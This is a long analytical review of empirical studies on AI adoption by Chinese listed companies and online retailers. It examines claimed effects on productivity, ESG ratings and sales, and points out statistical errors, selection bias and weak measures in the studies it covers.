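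All three gaps before adoption are larger than any gap after it, although Jian and colleagues describe them as close to zero. The earlier gaps are statistically insignificant only because their standard errors are more than ten times as large as the later ones. Taken at face value, the estimates show that adopters were already ahead and gained nothing from adopting.

Green innovation, the claimed mechanism, accounts for almost none of AI's effect on productivity. AI raises the measure of green innovation by 0.0017, and each unit of green innovation raises log TFP by 0.0205, so the effect through this channel is 0.000035, about 1/3,000 of the total effect. The paper calls green innovation a significant channel because both coefficients are statistically significant.

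### How 0.5% became 8.2%

Some researchers count patents instead of words. He Xiaogang and Guo Xiaobin (2026), in *人工智能技术创新与企业全要素生产率*, studied AI patents at listed companies from 2010 to 2022. They labelled 10,000 patent summaries by hand, with help from ChatGPT-4 on the ambiguous ones, and used 9,000 of them to train a classifier built on Google's language model BERT. The classifier labelled 92–95% of patents correctly, compared with about 85% for a keyword search. A keyword search would wrongly count a patent for an undersea pipe fitting as AI because its summary mentions underwater robots, and would miss an AI patent for measuring people's height from video images.

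Accuracy is a weak test of a classifier when few patents concern AI. If 5% of them did, a classifier that labeled every patent as unrelated to AI would be 95% accurate.

He and Guo's estimates imply that 10% more AI patents go with about 0.5% higher total factor productivity (TFP). They report that a 10% increase in AI innovation raises TFP by about 8.2%, but that figure comes from a mistake in a footnote. Their coefficient is 0.0549, and both TFP and the patent count are in logarithms, so 10% more patents correspond to a rise in log TFP of 0.0549 × ln(1.1) = 0.0052. The footnote instead multiplies 0.0549 by 10 and divides by 6.7235, the average of log TFP. This treats a 10% increase as a rise of 10 in the logarithm, which would multiply the patent count by about 22,000.

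Even that figure is of little use for judging a typical company, since a company with no AI patents can't have 10% more. By the same coefficient, going from no AI patents in a year to one is associated with 3.9% higher TFP. For the invented company, 3.9% is worth $270,000 a year if TFP measures value added and $390,000 if it measures revenue. That is a lot for one patent to add, and the patent may instead be a sign that the company does more research of every kind, because He and Guo do not control for research spending or other patents.

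He and Guo conclude that invention patents and utility models, a simpler kind of patent, raise productivity, while patents on a product's appearance do not. But the three coefficients are almost the same, at 0.043, 0.046 and 0.044, and the last is statistically insignificant only because its standard error is larger. If patents on appearance are associated with as much extra productivity as patents on inventions, the patent count is probably a proxy for something else.

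The instrument doesn't remove this problem because it is each company's own AI patent measure from the previous year, multiplied by a growth rate that is the same for every company. A well-managed company that patented more last year would also be more productive this year, whatever AI contributed.

### Pilot zones for AI

Ren Yuxin and He Zhengchu (2025), in *城市数智化发展与企业新质生产力*, used data on 2,860 listed companies from 2016 to 2022 to compare companies in 18 cities that the government named as AI pilot zones with companies elsewhere. The two groups had similar trends before the policy, and the result held with a method designed for staggered adoption.

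The outcome is an index of "new quality productive forces", a phrase President Xi Jinping introduced in 2023 for growth driven by advanced technology. The index combines 21 indicators, including the share of staff in research, the number of patents and the frequency of digital terms in annual reports. The policy raised the index by 0.1899, which Ren and He interpret as an 18.99% improvement. But the average index value is 1.40, so the increase is about 13.5% of that.

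Neither percentage can be converted into money. A company could raise its score by hiring researchers, filing patents and writing more about digital technology, without producing any more than before. The word *productive* in the index's name therefore doesn't mean that it measures productivity.

Beijing and Shanghai also contribute nothing to the estimate. The regression has a separate constant for each province in each year, and both cities count as provinces. All the companies in each city came under the policy at the same time, so the constants absorb any effect it had on them.

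The estimate covers all of the policy's effects, not only the spread of AI. Ren and He found that the policy also brought companies more government subsidies for digital technology and attracted skilled workers to the cities. *创新驱动政策提升企业人工智能技术* (Lin, 2026) uses the same zones to study companies' AI technology, and *人工智能何以赋能做强做优做大实体经济?* (Ji, Liu and Ma, 2026) uses them to study how fully factories use their capacity.

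### "Generative AI" in 2015

A few papers claim to measure generative AI itself. *Digital transformation and new quality productivity* (Cui, Wan and Shin, 2025) uses 9,280 company-years from 1,160 listed companies between 2015 and 2022. Its index of generative AI runs from 0 to 0.87 and averages 0.316. The outcome is another composite index, which combines value added per employee, patents per unit of research spending, product quality and flexibility. Companies with a generative AI index one standard deviation higher scored higher on the outcome index by about 4.5% of its average (0.238 × 0.097 ÷ 0.512).

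The data end in 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China. Cui and colleagues say they counted companies' partnerships with OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. But DeepSeek was founded on 17 July 2023, according to Zhiyan Consulting's *Deepseek技术全景解析* (2025), and Alibaba introduced Qwen the same year, so no company could have had a partnership with either by the end of 2022.

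Elsewhere in the paper, Cui and colleagues instead describe the index as a combination of investment, patents, skilled staff and the number of business functions that use generative AI. Some of these could have existed before 2022. Generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images, date from 2014, and companies were patenting language technology throughout the period. The index could therefore be a rough measure of research on language and images, but it can't measure the office assistants and coding tools that companies have bought since 2023.

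Cui and colleagues found that generative AI strengthened the benefits of digital transformation, with a coefficient of 0.246 for the whole period and 0.217 for the years before the pandemic. Because the effect was nearly as strong before anyone sold generative AI tools, it must come from something else, perhaps a company's general technical ability.

### Labour costs and operating efficiency

Han, Cao and Wang (2026), in *人工智能应用缓解新索洛悖论的机制研究*, studied labour productivity at listed companies from 2012 to 2023. The title refers to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. They conclude that AI use helps to resolve this paradox. Besides the usual regression, they used double machine learning, which allows the controls to affect the results in more complicated ways. Double machine learning still can't adjust for anything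 missing from the data, such as the quality of managers.

A rise in output per employee may also reflect a change in who counts as an employee. Liu, Zhang and Tian, in *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*, used online job advertisements from 2014 to 2024 instead of annual reports. When a company's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, flexible staff, such as temporary or outsourced workers, made up 1.13 percentage points more of its recruitment. They argue that AI simplifies some tasks enough for cheaper flexible workers to take over from full-time staff, and find that this lowers labour costs and raises operating margins.

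As in the earlier outsourcing example, revenue per employee rises if the company leaves these workers out of its reported headcount. Shareholders would benefit from the higher margins, but much of the gain would come from lower pay.

Results for operating efficiency are also less uniform than those for TFP. Cui and colleagues report that the cost of goods sold was about 1.9 percentage points lower as a share of revenue at companies with a generative AI index one standard deviation higher, although the doubts about their index apply here too. The research cited in *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* found no improvement on either of its two measures of operating efficiency.

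### The case for the positive findings

The best argument for these studies is that different measures of AI lead to the same conclusion. Companies can easily add the word "AI" to a report, but a patent takes more effort, and a job advertisement usually means the company wants to hire someone. If exaggerated reports fully explained the findings, the results for patents should be weaker or absent.

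The main regressions of Jian and colleagues and of He and Guo also include a constant for each company, so permanent differences between companies can't explain their results. He and Guo left out software and IT companies, which removes many firms that simply sold AI to others. Their standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for each unit of the logarithm, so the association is very unlikely to have arisen by chance. Xu (2025), in *Is AI a Key Driving Force for Chinese Total Factor Productivity Growth?*, posted the data and code for a study written with Frank Song, so others can check the work.

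A positive effect is plausible too. Acharya and colleagues found a gain of similar size at US companies that installed AI software before 2022. The Chinese patent and hiring measures also tend to identify companies that build their own systems.

### Reasons for doubt

A company that is growing quickly is likely to file more patents, hire more specialists and write more about AI, which can bias the estimated effect of adoption. Large samples don't remove this bias, and neither do robustness checks that only change the AI measure or the TFP method. In Jian and colleagues' data, adding company size to the regression cuts the estimated gain from 19% to 11.5%, even with company fixed effects. This suggests that companies tended to adopt AI while they were expanding, and other changes that came with the expansion may account for part of the remaining 11.5%.

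Some regressions may also lack the company constants that the papers list. One way to check is to compare R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression explains, with adjusted R², which subtracts a penalty for every coefficient. Cui and colleagues report an R² of 0.302 and an adjusted R² of 0.294 for their basic result. With constants for 1,160 companies, the adjusted figure should be about 0.20. The gap they report corresponds to roughly 100 coefficients, which would be enough for industry and year constants but not for company constants.

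Jian and colleagues' regression with an instrument shows a similar sign. The table lists company constants as included, yet the R² is 0.58, compared with 0.77 in the main regression. The instrument is "the degree of AI development", which the paper doesn't define further. Its F statistic, which measures how strongly it predicts adoption, is about 46,000, while researchers usually look for at least 10. An instrument that strong is probably another measure of the company's own AI use, with the same selection problem.

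Companies also have reasons to present themselves as advanced, because officials give subsidies and tax relief for technology, and for much of this period local governments paid companies to file patents. A company that is good at winning government support may write more about AI, patent more and receive more orders from state customers. Those orders would raise its revenue, and therefore its measured TFP, even if AI contributed nothing.

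Researchers have credited several other policies with raising productivity at the same companies. Ma and Zhan attribute a gain to the data-security law, and *大数据发展、人工智能应用与全要素生产率* (2025) attributes one to pilot zones for big data, which it says worked partly by encouraging companies to use AI. Where the policies overlapped in time and place, the studies may be attributing part of the same gain to different policies. Ren and He adjust for only one other programme, a set of national innovation zones.

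Studies that find no effect are rare. The closest is *The Heterogeneous Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Total Factor Productivity* (Xu and Han, 2026), which covers 3,366 companies from 2015 to 2023. Xu and Han found that companies with outdated equipment or few skilled staff gained most, while technologically advanced companies in very competitive markets gained little. Null results may be rare partly because researchers have many choices to make, such as the word list, the TFP method and the controls. If they try several combinations and publish only those that show a gain, the published gains will be too large. Readers can't easily check for this when papers leave out their robustness results, as He and Guo did for lack of space.

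### What newer data could show

The panels described here end between 2022 and 2024. China's government first approved domestic chatbots for public use at the end of August 2023, so the latest year in Jian and colleagues' data includes only four months in which any employee could openly use one. DeepSeek released its R1 model, which anyone could download and adapt, in January 2025. Companies published their 2025 accounts by the end of April 2026, so researchers have had one full year of results to study.

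The early research on DeepSeek concerns share prices. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that shares in US companies with high exposure to generative AI gained an average of 1.2% relative to those in less exposed companies around DeepSeek's release. The gain was larger at companies that were short of funds or had confidential information to protect, which fits the idea that a free model they could run themselves lowered the cost of adoption. The study reflects investors' expectations of US companies and does not measure output at Chinese ones.

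A better Chinese panel could calculate each company's exposure from its job advertisements before 2023, as the data used by Liu and colleagues would allow, and then follow its accounts through 2025 and beyond. A productivity gain that began only after 2023 would be hard to attribute to the general technical ability that older indexes seem to capture. For now, *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) provides better evidence on generative AI itself, from field experiments in online retail, but it measures sales rather than a whole company's productivity.

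## ESG ratings of Chinese listed companies

Several research groups have studied whether AI raises the ESG ratings of Chinese listed companies, the grades that agencies give for environmental, social and governance conduct. Most report that it does, but the increases are small, usually less than a tenth of one grade. A company could also achieve them by reporting more, without polluting less or treating its staff better.

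### From a hundred data points to one grade

China Securities Index Company bases its ESG ratings on more than 100 data points per company, according to Seneca ESG's *China Securities Index Company Releases ESG Rating Methodology* (2023). It combines them into 22 categories, then 14 themes, then separate environmental, social and governance scores, and sorts the results into ten grades from AAA to D. The data come mainly from companies' own annual and social-responsibility reports, with some from government agencies and the news media.

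Most of the studies use ratings from another Chinese agency, Huazheng. According to *Artificial intelligence technology application and corporate ESG performance* (2025), Huazheng rates every company on the mainland exchanges, using a similar structure of more than 130 data points, 26 indicators and 14 themes. Huazheng has nine grades, from C to AAA, which researchers number from 1 to 9. The average company scores a little over 4, between B and BB.

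By June 2024, only 2,090 companies, 38.9% of those listed on the mainland, had published an ESG report, according to *AI-Driven Corporate Sustainability* (Wu and Ivashkovskaya, 2026). A company's rating can therefore depend heavily on how the agency treats missing data. Suppose a chemical company's figures would earn 80 points on each of four environmental items, but it publishes only two of them. It would score 40 with an agency that gives zero for missing items and 80 with one that ignores them. If it publishes the other two figures the next year, its score with the first agency doubles, although nothing has changed at its plants.

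Besides choosing different items and weights, agencies can measure the same item in different ways. One might compare a company's emissions with the industry average, while another checks whether the company has published a target for cutting them.

Wu and Ivashkovskaya's results show how much the choice of rating agency can matter. They measured how often companies used 73 AI terms in their annual reports from 2013 to 2022, relative to report length. When this measure was one standard deviation higher, a company's Bloomberg score was higher by 4.5% of a standard deviation, but its Huazheng grade was higher by only 0.6% of one. The Bloomberg scores average 30 out of 100, which suggests they are Bloomberg's disclosure scores, which measure how much a company publishes. The Huazheng results may contain an error, because the coefficients imply that the average company has a grade below zero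 unless the year constants are implausibly large.

### Three ways AI could raise a grade

The most direct argument is that generative AI improves disclosure. Environmental and social data are scattered across a company's factories, personnel files and supplier contracts. A language model can collect them, check them for gaps and draft the report, so the rating agency finds more of the items it looks for. *How Can Generative AI Promote Corporate ESG Performance?* tests this with the number of financial analysts who follow a company. That is a weak measure of disclosure, since a company's size and popularity with investors also attract analysts.

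The second argument is that AI helps companies develop greener products. It can search scientific literature and screen materials, which makes development cheaper. The same study and Shen and colleagues both find that companies with more AI apply for more green patents. In the first study, a company that mentions generative AI three times in a year applies for about 6% more than one that doesn't mention it. But a patent application doesn't show that the company uses the invention, or that its emissions fall.

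The third argument is that AI strengthens internal control, the checks that prevent fraud and accounting errors. AI software can flag an unusual payment that a fixed rule would miss. Shen and colleagues find that companies using AI score higher on a commercial index of internal control. But spotting unusual payments is mainly done with predictive AI, so this argument supports claims about generative AI less strongly.

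Even if the first study's estimates are taken at face value, disclosure and green patents explain little of its result. Multiplying the coefficients along each path implies that disclosure accounts for about 7% of the association and green patents for about 5%.

### Six-hundredths of a grade

The study covers 23,631 company-years from 3,733 companies between 2012 and 2024. The researchers regressed each company's ESG grade on the logarithm of one plus its count of generative AI keywords, with eight control variables and industry and year fixed effects. They name ChinaBond as the rating agency in one place and Huazheng in another.

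The coefficient is 0.046, with a standard error of about 0.013. Going from no keywords to three raises the logarithm by 1.39, and so the grade by 0.064 of a step. The average increase would be the same if one company in sixteen moved up a full grade and the rest did not move. The same regression predicts an equal increase for a company with 27% more assets.

The researchers describe the result as a 0.046% improvement for every 1% increase in generative AI. This is a mistake, because the grade is not in logarithms. A 1% increase adds about 0.0005 of a step, or 0.01% of the average grade.

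The keyword list also covers much more than generative AI. It includes programming tools such as TensorFlow, image-recognition models such as ResNet, and short codes such as "T5", which is also a size of fluorescent lamp. Even so, more than four-fifths of the company-years must have no keywords, because the average logarithm is only 0.123 and a single keyword gives 0.69.

A bigger weakness is that the regression has no company fixed effects. It compares different companies in the same industry, so a well-run company that both earns good ESG ratings and experiments early with AI raises the estimate. The researchers' test found stable differences between companies that are correlated with the explanatory variables. They took this as support for industry and year fixed effects, but it is a reason to add company fixed effects.

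### What the robustness tests add

The researchers ran many further tests, and all the main ones gave a positive estimate. Some of these tests are not very informative. For example, the estimate from a random 80% of the same data was 0.047, which shows only that the result doesn't depend on a few companies.

The most useful test splits the data roughly at ChatGPT's release. The coefficient is 0.029 for 2022–2024, significant only at the 10% level, and −0.006 for 2012–2021, indistinguishable from zero. The earlier estimate slightly supports the researchers' case, because it suggests that companies that wrote about generative AI early did not already have better ESG ratings. But it is imprecise, and its margin of error includes an association as large as the later one.

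The estimate for the whole period, 0.046, is higher than the estimate for either part, although it would normally lie between them. The likely reason is that each industry has one constant for all 13 years. If software companies' grades rose after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, and these companies also began to write more about AI, the estimated effect of AI would wrongly include that rise. Separate regressions for each period avoid this problem, so 0.029 is more believable. It implies a gain of 0.04 of a step for three keywords.

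Two instruments gave much larger estimates, 0.383 and 0.118. The first is the average use of AI terms among other companies in the previous year. The second is based on the gap between a company's own keyword count and the average for its industry and province, so it can carry over any bias in that count. If both instruments were valid, they should produce similar estimates, unless they affected very different companies.

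The researchers also ran a difference-in-differences regression, which compares companies that ever mentioned generative AI with those that never did, before and after the start of 2022. The estimated gain is 0.155 of a step. Yet the two groups already differed by a statistically significant 0.195 in 2018, more than twice the gap in 2023. The constant and R² published for this regression are identical to those for the 2022–2024 test, which uses a fifth of the data, so at least some of the published figures seem to have been copied by mistake.

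### Applied AI, and cities with AI policies

Shen and colleagues avoid two of these problems by counting only companies whose reports describe AI already in use and by including a constant for each company. Using 22,931 company-years from 2009 to 2022, they find that a company's Huazheng rating is on average 0.033 of a grade higher in years when it uses AI, equivalent to one company in thirty moving up a grade.

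Using the adoption rate among other companies in the same industry as an instrument raises this estimate to 1.260, about 38 times as large. One sentence about AI would then raise a company's rating by more than a full grade, which seems implausible given how rating agencies work. Anything that raised both AI use and ratings across an industry, such as stricter reporting rules for heavy polluters, would inflate the result.

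The language model also classified nearly 40% of the companies as already using AI in 2009, and it is unclear what it counted as AI in the early years. The data end too early to cover much use of generative AI.

*Artificial intelligence technology application and corporate ESG performance* instead compares companies in China's AI pilot zones with companies elsewhere from 2011 to 2022. The zones raised companies' numerical Huazheng scores, which are out of 100, by 0.569 points. The gain remained after accounting for two other programmes, one for green finance and one for low-carbon cities. The environmental and governance scores improved, but the social score did not. As in the productivity studies that use these zones, this is the effect of the whole policy, not only of AI.

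### An index with unobservable parts

The largest estimate comes from Cui (2025), *Empirical Analysis of Digital Innovation's Impact on Corporate ESG Performance*. In 7,842 company-years from 2015 to 2023, companies with a generative AI index one standard deviation higher had ESG scores at least 0.2 standard deviations higher, about ten times the corresponding figure in the 2012–2024 study.

The index averages five items: the share of a company's IT budget spent on generative AI, its generative AI patents, the share of employees with relevant expertise, the number of business functions that use the technology, and the technology's prominence in the annual report. Outsiders can find the patents and read the report, and they might estimate expertise from job advertisements or online profiles. But Chinese accounts do not show the share of IT budgets spent on generative AI. Counting the business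 functions that use it would take a survey, and Cui names only two commercial databases, CSMAR and Wind, as sources.

The index ranges from 0.018 to 0.792. If zero means no use, every company in the sample would have used some generative AI in every year, including 2015, when almost no such products were on sale. The number of observations also stays at exactly 7,842 when Cui replaces the ratings with those of another agency, MSCI, which is unlikely to have rated exactly the same companies in the same years. Without the underlying data, the estimate deserves little weight.

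Cui's outcome measure is also a problem. It is another five-item index, and one item is how much ESG information a company chooses to publish, so a company could raise its score by publishing more, regardless of what it did about pollution or safety.

### Better conduct or better reports?

All these studies share this problem to some degree, because companies' reports supply both the AI measure and much of the information behind the rating. A company that hires a capable investor-relations team may write longer reports, mention AI more often and disclose more of the items that agencies look for. Its rating would then rise even if no employee used AI. Company fixed effects control for disclosure skill that a company has always had, but not for skill it gains during the study.

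Generative AI could also cause the improvement in reporting. The causal claim would then be right, but the researchers' explanation of cleaner production and better management would be wrong. Investors might still benefit from fuller reports, but people who live near the company's factories would not.

Some of the evidence fits the reporting explanation better. The pilot-zone researchers find that more disclosure raises the environmental score significantly but not the social or governance score. Wu and Ivashkovskaya find a much larger association with the Bloomberg score, which would also fit if that score mainly measures disclosure. However, green patents and internal controls take more than better writing, and official penalties can affect a rating even if the company doesn't disclose them.

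Wu and Ivashkovskaya also measure investor attention by how often people search for a company on Baidu, China's main search engine, and conclude that AI improves ESG scores only when attention is high enough. They interpret this to mean that companies without such scrutiny use AI to cut costs and neglect everything else. However, their attention threshold is 5.68 and average attention is 3.36, so by their own coefficients more AI lowers the Bloomberg score at a company with average attention. This contradicts their main finding.

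Environmental regulation strengthens the link between AI and ESG ratings in Wu and Ivashkovskaya's data but weakens it in the 2012–2024 study. Wu and Ivashkovskaya measure regulation by provincial spending on pollution control relative to industrial output, while the 2012–2024 study uses the share of environmental language in local government reports.

### Evidence that would decide

The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens around the time of adoption:

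| Explanation | Rating | Items the company publishes | Emissions measured by others | Fines and accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves conduct | Rises after adoption | May not change | Fall | Fall |
| AI improves reports | Rises after adoption | Increase | No change | No change |
| Companies that report well also talk about AI | Rises with or without AI | Increase with or without AI | No change | No change |

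The easiest test would use the agencies' own data to split each rise in a grade into the part from newly published items and the part from better figures on items the company already published. If nearly all of the rise came from new items, AI would have changed the company's reporting more than its ESG performance.

Emissions data need to come from outside the company. China requires large polluters to run automatic monitors that send readings to the authorities, and satellites can detect some pollutants over large plants. Companies' own figures can mislead even when companies report honestly, because a company that reports a source of emissions for the first time appears to pollute more even if its emissions haven't changed. LMU Munich's *Sustainability reports* covers company reports from 2014 to 2023. Companies increased the number of indicators they disclosed by 52.4% on average. Direct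 emissions fell considerably, but reported indirect emissions from suppliers and customers grew more than fivefold.

The Munich figures also show that reporting can improve quickly. In 2014, companies with low ESG ratings disclosed 39.4% fewer indicators than the top tenth of performers, but by 2023 they disclosed only 6.8% fewer.

Researchers could use public records of environmental fines, workplace accidents and penalties from the securities regulator to help test companies' conduct, if they adjusted for how often officials inspect each company. A finding of no effect would be informative only if its margin of error were narrow, because a gain of 0.04 of a grade might accompany only a tiny fall in emissions.

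Researchers would also have to include the emissions of the AI itself. A company that rents a chatbot uses electricity in someone else's data centre, so its direct emissions don't change. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Reality*, written for the rating agency Sustainalytics, Felleca, Bird and Rojas (2026) say that data centres' demand for power is significantly increasing carbon emissions.

### Other countries and other ratings

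There is very little evidence outside China. No study appears to have tested whether adopting generative AI changes the ESG ratings of listed companies in the US or Europe, or the credit ratings of listed companies anywhere. *ESG Ratings, Scope Emissions, and Corporate Creditworthiness* (Lukács and Tóth, 2025) combines credit ratings, ESG ratings and emissions for the 100 largest listed companies in the US and the EU. It does not examine AI adoption, but data of this kind would suit such a test.

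The closest evidence on stock analysts' ratings concerns AI use by the analysts rather than by the companies. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) compares analysts' recommendations before and after they first used language models in their research. The average MSCI ESG score of the companies they recommended buying rose from 4.17 to 4.52, a statistically significant increase. The average for companies they recommended selling rose by 0.11, which could be chance. With ESG scores from another provider, LSEG, the difference for buy recommendations is significant only at the 10% level. These are simple averages, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the rise. Even so, using language models may have led analysts to give more weight to good ESG scores, whether or not the companies themselves have adopted AI.

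## Experiments and tool roll-outs on online retail platforms

Companies choose whether to adopt AI, which undermines most comparisons between listed companies. Online retailers can avoid this problem by giving a new tool to a random half of their customers, leaving the other half with the old version, and comparing what the two groups spend.

### What a randomised test can show

If a platform chooses at random which customers get a tool, both groups contain about the same share of loyal shoppers, bargain hunters and people who would have bought anyway. They also see the same prices and economic news. A difference in spending that is too large to be chance must come from the tool. The researcher needs no matching, instrument or assumption about parallel trends, and knows exactly which tool was introduced and when.

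An experiment on a retail platform compares one company's customers with and without the tool, so anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. If the retailer spent $50 million preparing its data and reorganising its staff, that cost doesn't appear in the measured difference between the groups. A test of a few weeks also ends before customers tire of the tool or learn to trust it, and before competitors copy it.

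Competitors can greatly change the effect of generative AI. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) studies an online marketplace for creative work. After generative AI arrived, orders and total revenue rose but the average price fell, mainly because cheap personal orders grew faster than expensive commercial ones. A test at one seller that held prices fixed would have missed these market-wide changes.

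A test with ten million customers still covers only one company. Its margin of error measures how much the result might change with other customers, but not how much it might change at another company.

### Seven tests at one retailer

Fang and colleagues report seven tests on one of the world's largest cross-border retail platforms, which sells its own goods and those of hundreds of thousands of mostly small sellers to buyers in more than 100 countries. The tests ran at various times between September 2023 and June 2024. One of the five researchers worked for the platform, and two others were its consultants.

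The platform shared detailed sales data for five of the tests. It randomised customers in four of these and products in the fifth.

| Where the platform added AI | What the comparison group got | Sample | Sales | Share who bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | An automatic message that no help was available | 44,614 customers | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Search queries | Basic translation | 1.8 million customers | +2.9% | +1.2% |
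| Product descriptions | The existing text, often little or none | 4.8 million customers | +2.1% | +1.3% |
| Marketing messages on phones | About 2,000 messages written by staff | 13.7 million customers | +1.6% (not significant) | +3.0% |
| Titles of Google adverts | The existing titles | 1.2 million products | −4.5% (not significant) | −3.3% (not significant) |

The chatbot's gain is large mostly because the comparison group got an automatic message and no answer, so the platform also tested human agents. By the published percentages, customers spent an average of $1.69 with the automatic message, $1.89 with human agents, $1.96 with the chatbot, and $2.11 with a chatbot that could pass difficult questions to a person. So about three-quarters of the chatbot's gain came from answering the question at all, and its 3.7% lead over human agents could be chance. Its 16.3% gain over the automatic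 message is also imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 5% to 28%.

The search test covered Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which the platform had translated poorly. The platform translates each query into English before searching for products, and generative AI interpreted customers' meaning more accurately. Customers clicked on a larger share of the products they saw.

AI-written product descriptions helped for a similar reason. The platform's Chinese suppliers usually send pictures with a little Chinese text in them, while foreign customers expect a written list of features. AI text raised sales by 6.5% where the old description had fewer than 50 words, but brought no significant gain where it was longer.

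The marketing test was harder to interpret, because only about 40% of the treatment group got AI messages and hardly anyone in either group bought anything. The Google titles may have failed because the platform hadn't adapted the model to advertising. In one title for sunglasses, the model dropped "New Arrival" from the beginning, where shoppers would have seen it first.

The platform's own staff analysed the last two tests, neither of which measured sales. In one, an AI agent that helped sellers contest chargebacks, in which a buyer asks for a payment to be reversed, raised their success rate by 15%. In the other, live translation for English-speaking agents in the Philippines raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%.

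In the tests that raised sales, more customers bought something, but the average basket did not grow. Less experienced customers gained most. Returns did not rise and customer ratings did not fall. In a randomised test on a platform that sells through live video, access to an AI assistant raised sales by 3% and cut the return rate by 12.55% (Nordqvist, 2026, *An AI shopping assistant increased sales in a livestream experiment*). If customers had previously returned a fifth of what they bought, sales after refunds would have risen by about 6%.

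### Five dollars a customer

Fang and colleagues estimate that the first four tools together add $4.63 to $5.18 in sales per customer a year. They multiply each gain by the number of test periods in a year. The chatbot test lasted two months, so they multiply its $0.274 gain by six to get $1.64. The higher total also includes $2.63 from search, $0.54 from descriptions and $0.37 from marketing messages.

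Half of the $5 total therefore comes from search, which has a 95% range of about $0.13 to $5.13. The calculation also assumes that a typical customer asks a pre-purchase question every two months, although the chatbot test included only customers who had asked one. The $5 applies to someone who uses all four services regularly, not to the average buyer among the platform's hundreds of millions.

Some of the extra sales may also be purchases that customers would have made later. Fang and colleagues checked whether customers bought less elsewhere on the platform and found no significant drop, but they couldn't check later months or other retailers.

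### More sales or more productivity?

An earlier version of the paper treated the sales gains as gains in total factor productivity (TFP). If output rises by 2% while capital, labour and prices stay the same, TFP rises by 2%. The researchers argued that the tests met these conditions because prices did not change, the platform already had the computers, and the AI replaced only three to five outsourced workers.

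The current version makes the more cautious claim that "sales productivity" rose, meaning more sales from the same customers or products. The caution is justified because a warehouse may pack 2% more parcels for a week without hiring anyone, but probably not for a year. If the retailer eventually needs 2% more staff and equipment to handle 2% more sales, its revenue has risen but its TFP hasn't, and the cost of running the models would lower its TFP.

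The percentages also apply only to the customers in each test. A 16.3% gain among people who ask questions before buying would be a much smaller gain in the company's total sales, even if all the earlier version's assumptions held.

### A 51.6% gain for small sellers

Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied sellers on a leading Chinese e-commerce platform, which in 2024 built generative AI into the software that sellers use to run their shops. The first tools, in April, created and edited pictures, videos and titles. From July, others produced daily reports, suggested products and suppliers, and helped with promotions, customer service and deliveries. Sellers got a month free and then paid RMB 99 (about $14) a month.

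The researchers used platform records of which sellers used the tools, for what, and how much they sold each month from October 2023 to July 2025. They matched adopters with similar non-adopters and used difference-in-differences, focusing on sellers with annual sales below RMB 5 million (about $700,000). Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6% and the number of orders by 47.0%, so the average order value rose by only about 3%.

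They propose two mechanisms. The first is cheaper routine work. Adopters produced more pictures and text, changed listings more often and spent less staff time on each order. Sellers whose costs had been highest relative to sales gained most. The second is better information. A small shop has little data on what customers want, and its customers may not be able to tell what it is selling. The AI draws on data from the whole platform, and adopters posted fuller product information. Gains were largest where demand was hard to predict and customers often failed to find suitable products.

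Both mechanisms are plausible, but part of the evidence would look the same if neither were at work. If orders rise by 47% and staff work the same hours, staff time per order falls by 32%, regardless of why orders rose. A shop that is expanding for some other reason would also add pictures and change its listings.

The researchers also conclude that AI enlarged the market instead of moving sales from non-adopters to adopters. In product categories where information had been poor, existing sellers sold more, and more new sellers and products appeared. This makes it less likely that adopters gained only at the expense of other sellers on the platform, but the extra customers could still have come from other platforms or physical shops.

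### Where the gap could come from

The chatbot's 16.3% and the sellers' 51.6% measure different things, since the 51.6% covers a shop's total monthly sales. One way to compare them is to use the platform tests to estimate the effect on a shop that used several tools at once.

If every customer of a small shop benefited from the chatbot, the better search, the descriptions and the marketing messages, and the gains multiplied, sales would rise by 24% (1.163 × 1.029 × 1.021 × 1.016). On these generous assumptions, bundling would explain about 8 of the 35 points between the two results. If the shop also had poor descriptions, as many small shops probably do, the gain from better descriptions would be 6.5% instead of 2.1%, and the total would be about 30%. That would leave roughly 22 points to be explained by tools that Fang and colleagues didn't test, other advantages of being small, and selection.

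Selection could easily explain the gap that remains after matching. Shops can be matched on past sales, but not on their owners' plans. An owner about to add fifty products has more reason to pay for a tool that writes product descriptions. If one adopter in five was going to double its sales anyway, and none of the matched shops were, the estimate would be 20 percentage points too high.

The 51.6% sales increase also seems high given the tool's price. With an increase that large, a shop with monthly sales of RMB 2,000 that earned 10% on each extra sale would gain about RMB 103 a month, slightly more than the fee. Almost any larger shop should then profit from the tool, yet enough sellers did without it to form a comparison group. Some may not have known about it or had time to try it, but others may have correctly judged that it would do little for them.

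Barwick and colleagues report that they also find the gain in instrumental-variable estimates. This supports the result only if the instruments affect sales solely through the AI, which is hard to guarantee when the same platform supplies the tool, advertises it and decides which products shoppers see.

The average percentage gain can also overstate the growth in sellers' combined sales, because it counts small sellers as much as large ones. If one shop grows from RMB 1,000 to RMB 2,000 a month and another from RMB 100,000 to RMB 103,000, their average gain is 51.5%, but their combined sales rise by only 4%. The smallest sellers in the study had the largest percentage gains, so adopters' total sales probably grew by much less than 51.6%.

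A randomised trial would be a practical way to measure selection bias directly. Jin and Sun (2020), in *Lifting Growth Barriers for New Firms*, ran a training programme as a randomised experiment with over two million new online sellers, and those with access earned more. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Data Analytics Products to Drive SME Growth*, used matching to study data tools for small sellers, while Bar-Gill, Brynjolfsson and Hak (2023), in *Helping Small Businesses become more Data-Driven*, tested such tools in a field experiment on eBay. Using both methods on the same AI tool would show how biased the matched estimate is.

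### What carries over to a large listed company

The platform tests are good evidence that generative AI can increase sales at a large, established company. If a listed online retailer has revenue of $10 billion, and a fifth of it comes from customers whose searches it handles badly, a 2.9% gain on those sales would add about $60 million, or 0.6% of revenue. If the retailer keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar after paying for goods and delivery, it would earn about $15 million before the cost of the AI. That gain is worth having, but a 0.6% rise in revenue would be too small to detect in a panel like Rice and Guerrini's.

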